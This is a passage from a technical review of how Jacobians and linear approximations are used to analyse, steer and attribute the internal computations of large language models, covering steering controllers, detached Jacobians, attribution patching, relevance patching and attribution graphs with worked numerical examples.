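A state of exactly 0 or 1 passes through unchanged. At 0 the slope is 0.8, so for a change of 0.1 the linear prediction after one layer is 0.08. The true value is 0.0856, an error of about 7%. After ten layers the prediction is 0.0107 and the true value is 0.0155, an error of about 30%.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tracked errors through all the layers of real models, but in a setting that keeps the errors small. They wanted to steer activations, which means pushing a model's internal states in a chosen direction while it generates text. They used a linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering that looks for the smallest pushes that bring a system close to a target. The regulator needs the layer Jacobians to predict how a push at one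 layer will affect later ones.

They derived a bound on how far the steered states can drift from a reference run, in which each layer adds an error of up to $\frac{1}{2}L_k\|\delta_k\|^2$. For $L_k$, they used the largest values they saw in sampled runs of Gemma-2-2B. The actual drift stayed within the bound at every layer. However, the controller was active in all these runs, measuring the state at each layer and pushing it back towards the reference. In the formulas, the matrix that carries errors forward is $J_k - K_k$, where $K_k$ represents the controller's response. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can contain linearisation errors, but it doesn't measure how fast they grow without a controller, as in most interpretability work.

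The linear approximation was less accurate on unusual inputs. Skifstad and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, and also started from a Japanese prompt and steered towards a reference run on code. In both cases, larger linearisation errors loosened the bound, but the controller still kept the states close to their targets.

### Comparing Jacobians across inputs

Computing new Jacobians for every prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues computed one per layer at an average state and reused it. This isn't the same as averaging the Jacobians from many prompts. Reuse makes sense if the Jacobian barely changes between prompts, in which case linear predictions would also work for large changes in the state.

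To test this, they sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, middle-layer scores were around 0.5. They report the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models.

These scores overstate how interchangeable the matrices are. The formula compares only the matrices' output directions (the leading left singular vectors, weighted by their singular values) and ignores their input directions. Take

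$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ and $X$ both write only to the first output, with the same strength, so comparing their leading directions gives a perfect score of 1. But a change to the first input passes through $W$ in full and has no effect through $X$. Two layers could therefore score highly even when the same ablation matters for one and not for the other.

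The steering results are a more practical test. Skifstad and colleagues compared their method, A-LQR, with several existing methods and with S-PID, a simpler feedback controller they built. S-PID has the same targets but doesn't use Jacobians, so it is the fairest comparison. The truthfulness score in the table is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Toxic outputs, unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR | Truthfulness score, unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR |
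|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

A-LQR did better than S-PID in every row, and better than the other baselines tested on these models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, A-LQR and S-PID were level on truthfulness. Steering Qwen-2.5-14B towards truthfulness with A-LQR lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 78.8% to 71.7%.

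This does not measure the Jacobian's accuracy. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, S-PID worked better at moderate target strengths. At one such setting, it cut toxic outputs in Gemma-2-2B from 33% to 4.5%, while A-LQR cut them to 12.4%. A-LQR did better at extreme targets, where S-PID's text became repetitive and incoherent. Linear predictions should be least reliable at those targets. Skifstad and colleagues think A-LQR copes better because it keeps its pushes small. Its Jacobians only have to be accurate enough to choose sensible pushes, since feedback corrects their errors.

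### Stable regions and their edges

A single Jacobian may not describe how the output changes between two states that are far apart. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for two prompts. They moved from one vector to the other in 50 equal steps, ran the remaining layers at each step, and measured how far the final-layer vector had moved from its original value.

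For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as two sentences that differ only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space of internal states contains stable regions, within which the output varies little, separated by sharp boundaries.

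The toy model behaves the same way if we stack 30 of its layers. An input of 0.4 ends at 0.012 and an input of 0.6 ends at 0.988, although each layer is only mildly nonlinear. At 0, inside a region, the Jacobian of the whole stack is $0.8^{30} \approx 0.001$. It predicts that changing the input by 0.6 will move the output by less than 0.001, but the output moves by 0.988 because the state jumps to the next region. At 0.5, on the boundary, each layer has a slope of 1.1 and the stack has a Jacobian of about 17. This predicts that a change of 0.1 will move the output by 1.7, but the output moves by only 0.49 because the state soon settles into the next region.

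So a linear prediction can be accurate across one layer and fail across the whole model. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that these flat stretches become more pronounced the further the measurement is from the change. Janiak and colleagues' results in Qwen2-1.5B are consistent with this. When they replaced the vector after layer 7 instead of layer 1, leaving fewer layers to run, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

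The boundaries are sharper in larger models and after more training. Using 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in untrained models and steeper jumps as training went on. The jumps were also steeper in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. If the trend continues, long-range linear predictions from early layers would be worse in today's much larger models, but two model families are too few to infer that safely.

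They also report similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. The Gemma exception matters for the comparison with Skifstad and colleagues, whose main analysis of linearity uses a Gemma model. Skifstad and colleagues' checks on Qwen and Llama reduce this concern but do not remove it, because the similarity score ignores input directions in those models too.

Stable regions differ from the regions in which a network is exactly linear. A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, regions where no unit switches on or off and the Jacobian is constant. Qwen2's MLPs use smooth gates, but we can still count how many change sign. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the output typically crossed a single boundary between stable regions. Most switches barely affect the output, so counting them is a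 poor way to estimate how far a linear prediction will hold.

The distance to a boundary also depends on direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* rotates activations towards chosen directions while keeping their length constant, and reports that models are more sensitive along some directions than others. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes the regions as attracting basins, into which successive layers draw nearby states, and finds that steering moves activations from one basin to another. In its experiments on switching a model's output language, adjusting the steering strength to move the state into another basin worked better than using a fixed strength. A derivative at the starting state gives the initial effect of steering, but not how strong the steering must be to move the state into another basin.

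### Which changes the evidence covers

The best-supported use of a Jacobian is predicting how the next layer responds to a change of about a tenth of one layer's update. Larger changes between similar contexts may also be predictable, since the output moved steadily between similar prompts in Janiak and colleagues' small examples. However, they didn't compare the output curves with Jacobians. The least promising case is an early source layer with the rest of the model still to run. The evidence for middle and late source layers is thin, consisting of one smoother set of curves from layer 7 and similarity scores that leave out half of each matrix.

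None of these studies measured the error in predicting how a full ablation or swap changes the state at the end of the model. They all changed the state at one token and measured the effect at the same token, so they give no error figures for effects that attention carries to later positions, where the Jacobian can miss a large response if the softmax is saturated. A researcher who needs a particular prediction can test it by applying a tenth of the change, then half, then all of it, with one forward pass each, and comparing each result with $J\delta$.

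## Can a linear map reproduce the model's output exactly?

A linear map can reproduce the model's output for one text at a time. Researchers can construct matrices that, multiplied by the text's input vectors, give the output to within rounding error. But these matrices are not Jacobians in the ordinary sense, and they don't predict how the output changes when the input does.

### Sensitivity and reconstruction

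For a small change $\delta$ in the input, the Jacobian product $J\delta$ approximates the change in output, $f(h+\delta)-f(h)$. A matrix $M$ that reproduces the output itself must satisfy $Mh = f(h)$, which $J$ need not do. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1x_2,\; x_1^2+x_2)$ at $h=(2,3)$, the output is $(6,7)$, but $Jh$ is $(12,11)$.

We can build a matrix that does reconstruct the output by writing each term as a factor times an input and treating the factor as a constant. The term $x_1^2$ becomes 2 times $x_1$. The term $x_1x_2$ becomes either 3 times $x_1$ or 2 times $x_2$, so there are two candidate matrices. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each matrix to the change $\delta=(0.1,-0.1)$.

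| Matrix | Rows | Times $h$ | Times $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | (3, 2) and (4, 1) | (12, 11) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| $x_2$ constant in the product | (3, 0) and (2, 1) | (6, 7) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| $x_1$ constant in the product | (0, 2) and (2, 1) | (6, 7) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| True value | | (6, 7) | (0.09, 0.31) |

Both reconstructing matrices get the output exactly right and the change badly wrong.

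The product $Jh$ is the rate at which the output changes as we scale up the whole input. If doubling the input doubles the output, $Jh$ equals $f(h)$, so the Jacobian reconstructs the output. ReLU networks without bias terms behave this way. A perspective from Arcadia Science, a biology research company, uses the ordinary Jacobians of such networks to reconstruct their outputs exactly. In the example, doubling the input quadruples $x_1x_2$, so the Jacobian returns 12, twice the correct value.

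### Why the Jacobian fails after normalisation

Most current language models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Leaving out the learned scaling that follows, it computes $N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,h/\|h\|$. As *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) points out, rescaling the input doesn't change the result, because the divisor grows by the same factor. So $N(\alpha h) = N(h)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=1$ gives

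$$J_N h = 0.$$

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) uses this identity to prove that, at the last layer, the gradient of the training loss is perpendicular to the state.

The matrix itself has a simple form, which *Transforming Rank* (2026) writes as a rescaling times a projection:

$$J_N = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\left(I - \hat h\hat h^\top\right), \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

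The projection removes the part of any change that lies along $h$. For $h = (3,4)$, the length is 5 and $\hat h$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so

$$J_N h = \frac{\sqrt2}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

while the actual output is $(0.85, 1.13)$.

In practice, models add a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The product is then $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+s)$ times the output, where $s$ is the mean square of the entries. In this example $s = 12.5$, so with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ the fraction is less than a millionth.

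Now take one sublayer, which normalises its input, computes an update $g$ and adds it to the stream, so that $f(h) = h + g(N(h))$. Writing $G$ for the derivative of $g$, the chain rule gives

$$Jh = h + G\,J_N h = h.$$

Multiplying the Jacobian by the input $h$ gives back $h$ without the update the sublayer added. This is because scaling $h$ up by 1% adds 1% of $h$ to the residual stream but doesn't change the update.

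With a second sublayer, the product is no longer just $h$, but it still differs from the output. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two updates and $A_2$ the derivative of the second update with respect to its input. The second update doesn't depend on the length of its input, $h+u_1$, so $A_2(h+u_1)=0$ and therefore $A_2h = -A_2u_1$. The product for both sublayers is $h - A_2u_1$, while the output is $h+u_1+u_2$.

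This failure also affects gradient × input, a popular way of scoring which inputs matter. The method multiplies each input coordinate by the output's derivative with respect to that coordinate. For a single output, these scores sum to one entry of $Jh$, so they match the output only if the Jacobian reconstructs it. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that the sum shrinks to nearly zero at LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean.

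### How the detached Jacobian works

Ali and colleagues fixed the collapse by treating the normalisation divisor and the attention weights as constants when taking derivatives. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to build a matrix that reconstructs the whole output of a modern language model. He observes that each nonlinear operation in these models can be written as $A(x)\,x$, where $x$ is the input and $A(x)$ is a matrix that depends on it. To compute the detached Jacobian, he holds $A(x)$ at the value it had when the model ran and differentiates only the remaining $x$. The name comes from PyTorch's `detach` command, which leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant.

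If we detach the divisor in normalisation, treating it as a constant, the derivative is $\sqrt{d}/\|h\|$ times the identity, without the projection. Multiplying $h=(3,4)$ by $\sqrt2/5$ gives $(0.85, 1.13)$, which is the correct output. *Transforming Rank* uses this detached rescaling as an experimental control because it leaves the forward pass unchanged and removes only the projection from the derivative.

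In attention, the constants are the softmax weights, as in Elhage and colleagues' frozen attention. The head in the earlier example had weights of 0.047 and 0.953 on positions with values 1 and 4. With the weights held constant, the derivatives times the inputs add up to $0.047\times1 + 0.953\times4 = 3.86$, the head's output. The full derivatives give 4.26 because they include the pointing terms. Including the query derivative adds the same excess of 0.41 again. Ali and colleagues derive a general formula for the total excess, which is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that the head mixes.

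The third group of constants is in the MLPs. Qwen 3 uses the Swish function, $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, and Golden holds the sigmoid constant. At $x=2$ with $\beta=1$, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. The detached derivative is also 0.881, so multiplying it by $x$ reproduces the output. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by $x$ gives 2.18. Gemma 3's GELU function contains a similar factor. In Llama 3, the MLP multiplies two branches together, so Golden holds the gating branch constant and differentiates through the other.

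After these changes, the gradient passes only through fixed matrices and additions, so the whole model becomes a linear map of its input embeddings. Automatic differentiation then returns one matrix $M_i$ for each input token $x_i$, and the output $y$ is

$$y = \sum_i M_i x_i.$$

The method needs linear layers without bias terms, because multiplying $M_i$ by the input would leave out any constant that a bias added.

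The matrices must be recomputed for every text, since the divisors, attention weights and gates all depend on it. Unlike the on-off units of a ReLU network, these values vary smoothly, so even a tiny change to the input generally alters the matrices. Golden therefore calls the model pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear.

### What the reconstructions found

Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and included further demonstrations on Phi 4, OLMo 2, a Mistral model and a distilled DeepSeek model. In double precision, the norm of the reconstruction error was about $10^{-14}$ times the norm of the output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output. Computing all the matrices for eight tokens took about ten seconds with Llama 3.2 3B. For longer texts, he used an approximate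 method that finds only the leading singular vectors, which handled 100 tokens with Gemma 3 4B.

The tiny error confirms that the code holds the right factors constant, but it isn't evidence about what the model has learned. The reconstruction follows from algebra, so it would be just as accurate for a model with random weights.

The singular values are more informative. Golden summarises them by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and $d$ when all $d$ are equal. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. These averages aren't quite comparable because Llama's first token is a marker that starts every text, while Qwen's is a word. For later tokens, Qwen's stable ranks were higher than Llama's. The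 stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer fell steadily with depth.

Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But multiplying many matrices can produce a low stable rank without any training. If each of 28 layers multiplies the same direction by 1.2 and leaves another unchanged, a single layer has a stable rank of 1.69, while the whole stack has a stable rank of 1.00004. Comparing trained models with untrained ones would show how much of the low rank is learned. Each matrix also describes only one text, so a model could use a few directions for each text but very different ones across texts.

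Golden interpreted the singular vectors by translating them into tokens. He applied the unembedding to the left singular vectors, which describe the output, and matched the right singular vectors to the closest input embeddings. For the bridge prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most", and its leading left vectors decoded to tokens such as "most" and "first". The right vectors decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some unrelated tokens.

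He also decoded the maps from the input to each layer of Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only". The early layers gave unintelligible tokens. Words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appeared from about layer 25, and "only" became prominent later. Some of the token lists are very open to interpretation. One contained "Saddam", "Mosul" and "metaphor", followed by "Kuwait", "Nile" and "Edmonton", which Golden describes as locations with notable bridges.

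He compared Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen 3 4B on the 100 phrases. For 21 of them, both models' leading left vectors contained similar common continuations. For 38, Qwen's secondary vectors contained related tokens in other languages, such as the Chinese words for vase, bicycle and window for the phrase "The broken".

### Many matrices give the same output

For a single token in Llama 3.2 3B, where $d=3{,}072$, the condition $Mh=f(h)$ sets 3,072 equations for about 9.4 million matrix entries. The simplest solution is

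$$M = \frac{f(h)\,h^\top}{\|h\|^2}.$$

We can write this matrix down from the model's input and output alone. It reconstructs the output exactly and has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its left singular vector points along the output, so it decodes to the model's likely next tokens, and its right singular vector points along the input, so it decodes to the input word. Golden reports these same main properties for the leading singular vectors of the detached Jacobian, so they can't show that the detached Jacobian describes how the model computes its answer. The secondary vectors and the changes from layer to layer are better evidence, because this simple matrix has nothing comparable.

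The detached Jacobian comes from the model's weights, but it also depends on which terms we hold constant. Suppose an MLP unit computes $\text{Swish}(x_1)\cdot x_2$, with $\beta=1$ and the input $(2,3)$. The output is 5.28. Holding the gate $\text{Swish}(x_1)$ constant gives the row $(0, 1.76)$, which attributes the whole output to $x_2$. Holding $x_2$ and the sigmoid inside the Swish constant instead gives $(2.64, 0)$, which attributes it all to $x_1$. Both rows reconstruct 5.28, so we can't tell from their accuracy which is right. The ordinary derivative, $(3.27, 1.76)$, shows that the output is sensitive to both inputs.

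### Predicting the effect of a change

Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed, and attributes this to the strong curvature of the model's function. Curvature limits the ordinary Jacobian too, but the detached one has a more basic problem. If we write the model as $f(h) = M(h)h$, the product rule gives

$$J\delta = M\delta + (\partial_\delta M)\,h,$$

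where $\partial_\delta M$ is the first-order change in $M$ when $h$ changes by $\delta$. The detached Jacobian leaves out the second term. That term can be large even if $M$ barely changes, because it multiplies the whole vector $h$. In the two-dimensional example, with $x_2$ constant in the product, $M\delta$ is $(0.3, 0.1)$ and the missing term is $(-0.2, 0.2)$. Together they give the ordinary prediction, $(0.1, 0.3)$.

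As the change gets smaller, the error of the detached prediction shrinks only in proportion to it, so the relative error approaches a fixed value instead of zero. The model's actual response to small changes can still be close to linear. *Chaos in reason* shifted a token's state by different distances and found that the response grew as the distance to the power $0.993 \pm 0.007$, close to the exponent of 1 for a linear response.

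Scaling the input shows the difference most clearly. If we make every input embedding 10% longer, the detached Jacobian predicts that the output also becomes 10% longer in the same direction. An output taken after the final normalisation can't do this, because normalisation fixes the vector's length before the learned scaling is applied.

Golden replies that whether the linear map stays valid near an input matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and no real text lies a short distance away. This is a fair defence if the aim is to describe one computation on one text. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what would happen if a word were different, because that requires the matrices for the new text. It also doesn't apply in the middle of the model, where vectors don't have to match vocabulary entries and researchers routinely add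 or remove directions.

In his steering experiment, Golden applied matrices computed from one text to a different text. He computed the detached Jacobian from the input to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result into that prompt's state at the same layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in sentences about Arizona and New York. He takes this as validation that the matrices capture the model's semantic representations.

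A simpler explanation is that applying the matrix to a new prompt may just add a fixed "bridge" vector, as ordinary activation steering does. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends almost every input to nearly the same direction, up to sign and length. Adding only the leading left singular vector would test this explanation. If that worked equally well, the rest of the matrix wouldn't be needed to explain the steering.

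Other studies provide firmer evidence by removing parts of the input. Ali and colleagues used their detached gradients to rank input features, then added or removed features and tracked the model's behaviour. Their rankings beat existing methods in most of their tasks, so a map built for reconstruction can help identify which inputs matter, even though it mispredicts the effects of small changes. The ordinary Jacobian can also produce useful rankings. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by how far a small change to its embedding could move the output in a chosen direction. In token-removal tests, two versions of this score significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

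Neither study tests Golden's interpretation of the singular vectors. Golden co-wrote the Arcadia Science perspective, so it isn't an independent check either.

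## How are Jacobians used to explain a single prompt?

Researchers can estimate how much each internal component of a model contributed to its answer on one prompt by computing derivatives over a few passes through the model. They use these estimates to rank the components or to link them into a graph that traces the answer back to words in the prompt. In both cases, the estimates approximate the results of experiments that would require a separate run of the model for each component.

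### From activation patching to attribution patching

Suppose a model predicts "Spain" when prompted for the country Barcelona is in. To find the components behind this answer, researchers run the model on the same prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona and record its activations. They then rerun the original prompt, replace one component's activation with the recorded one, and let the rest of the model compute. If the score of "Spain" drops sharply, that component mattered for the answer.

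This experiment is called activation patching, and is also known as interchange intervention or causal tracing, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Zhang and Nanda found many variants and little agreement on how to run it (2024, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*).

Let $a$ be the component's activation on the first prompt, $a'$ its activation on the second, and $m$ the output measure, such as the log probability of "Spain". The effect of the patch is $m(a') - m(a)$. The main drawback is that every component needs its own forward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which uses the Barcelona example, reports 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

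Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces the experiment with its first-order estimate:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a'-a)^\top \nabla m(a).$$

The gradient is $J^\top u$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the component to the final state and $u$ is the gradient of $m$ at the final state. One backward pass computes this gradient for every component, so the method needs two forward passes to record $a$ and $a'$ and one backward pass, however many components there are.

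For example, let $m(a) = a_1a_2$, with $a = (2,3)$ and $a' = (3,1)$. The patch changes the output from 6 to 3, an effect of −3. The gradient at $a$ is $(3,2)$ and the difference in activations is $(1,-2)$, so the estimate is −1, which has the right sign but is only a third of the true size. If the activations change by a tenth as much, the estimate is −0.1 and the true effect is −0.12.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used the same approximation to estimate the importance of each connection between components. They reported that it beat existing methods for finding the subnetworks behind particular tasks.

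The results of both kinds of patching depend on which prompt supplies the base run. In the earlier redundancy example, $y = \min(1, a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, setting either input to zero does not change $y$. If we instead start from $a=b=0$ and restore one input to 1, $y$ rises from 0 to 1, exactly as the derivative predicts. Kramár and colleagues describe the first procedure as a test of whether an activation is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient.

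### Effects that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues rank all components by estimated effect and run real patches on those at the top. These patches reveal overestimated effects, but the method never patches important components whose estimates are too low to rank near the top. The corrections they propose therefore target these missed effects.

One cause of error is saturated attention, where the derivative can badly underestimate how much the attention weights will change. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplying the true change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. The approximation is still linear from the attention weights to the output. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

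A linear approximation can also miss a component whose effects along different paths nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by about 11%, putting it at −1, the estimated total is zero.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the model in the example has ten layers, blocking the one that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, and blocking any other gives 0. GradDrop divides the sum by nine rather than ten, because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0, so the result is 0.11. The close match with 0.1 is a coincidence, but the estimate is no longer zero, so the component doesn't look irrelevant.

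With both corrections, the method is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages. For attention components in the 12-billion-parameter model, most of AtP\*'s improvement over plain attribution patching came from recomputing the softmax.

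There is less evidence for GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that were missed without it, and compare each one's direct effect with its total effect. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, as we would expect if other paths cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so it must have been missed for another reason, such as cancellation between two indirect paths. Averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. GradDrop also requires up to one backward pass per layer.

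These tests measured whether the estimates put components in the right order. They didn't compare the estimated sizes with the true ones.

### Relevance patching

Nanda had suggested treating the normalisation divisor as a constant in the backward pass, and Kramár and colleagues expected this to help with patches to the residual stream. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader version of the idea, called relevance patching. This method keeps the difference $a'-a$ but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method designed to preserve the total of a score as it is passed backwards through a network.

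In their experiments, this coefficient is a modified gradient. They treat normalisation divisors and activation-function factors as constants, as Golden does in the detached Jacobian, and halve the gradient where an MLP multiplies two branches. Unlike Golden, they differentiate through the softmax.

Holding factors constant can improve predictions for large patches, which are common, even though the detached Jacobian mispredicts small changes. For example, suppose the input to RMS normalisation is $h=(3,4)$ and we replace it with $(5,0)$, which has the same length. The output changes by $(0.57, -1.13)$. Holding the divisor constant predicts this change exactly, because the divisor is the same before and after the patch. The ordinary Jacobian predicts $(0.91, -0.68)$ because it extrapolates from the first small step towards $(5,0)$, which shortens the vector, although the whole patch leaves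 its length unchanged.

Activation functions can behave similarly. For the Swish function at an input of 2, the detached slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve. If a patch sets the input to zero, the output changes by −1.76. The detached slope predicts this change correctly, while the ordinary derivative predicts −2.18. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues themselves attribute the gains to noisy gradients in large networks, but they didn't test which explanation matters more.

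Their main test used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", where A and B are names. The model should answer with A, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the results of real activation patching, rounded to two decimals, where 1 is perfect. AtP is attribution patching without the corrections in AtP\*.

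| Model | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
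| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better than plain attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the same number of passes. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, plain attribution patching's estimates had almost no correlation with the true effects of patching, so the choice of derivative can determine whether the method works.

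The results are weakest for the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where no correlation with relevance patching exceeded 0.62. One model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason, but the result gives little reason to trust the method on much larger models. All the numbers also come from a single task, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated effects have the right magnitude.

The choice of component also matters, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.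 Relevance patching found these features about as well as averaging gradients over ten points between the two activations, which takes several times as much computation.

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how one feature leads to another on a single prompt. A ranked list of features leaves out these links. They applied the method to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, both built by Anthropic.

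The first step is to train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold, and training penalises having many features active at once. In the largest version for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active on each token.

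With the substitute in place, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original model to predict. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the substitute misses, as a fixed error term, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

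An edge in the graph gives the direct effect of one feature on the input to another. Let source feature $s$ have activation $a_s$ and write the vector $d_{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and let target feature $t$ read the stream along the vector $e_t$. The edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_\ell e_t^\top J_\ell\, d_{s,\ell},$$

where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer. Ameisen and colleagues block the gradient at the MLPs when they compute it, so it includes only paths through skip connections and through the content that attention moves. Paths through MLPs instead appear in the graph as chains of features. Since everything between two features is now linear, a target's incoming edges add up exactly to its input.

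A graph can contain millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues compute how much each node influences the output through chains of any length. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to one. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these rescaled edges, with rows for targets and columns for sources, then $A^2$ sums the chains of two edges, $A^3$ the chains of three, and so on. The total influence is

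$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series is finite because edges only point forwards.

For a minimal graph, take a token (node 1), a feature (node 2) and an output score (node 3). Let the edges be 2 from token to feature, 1 from token to output, and −3 from feature to output. The feature's only input gets a weight of 1. The output's two inputs have sizes 1 and 3, so they become 0.25 and 0.75:

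$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0.25&0.75&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0.75&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 1&0.75&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The token has an influence of 1 on the output, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.75 goes through the feature. The feature's influence on the output is also 0.75.

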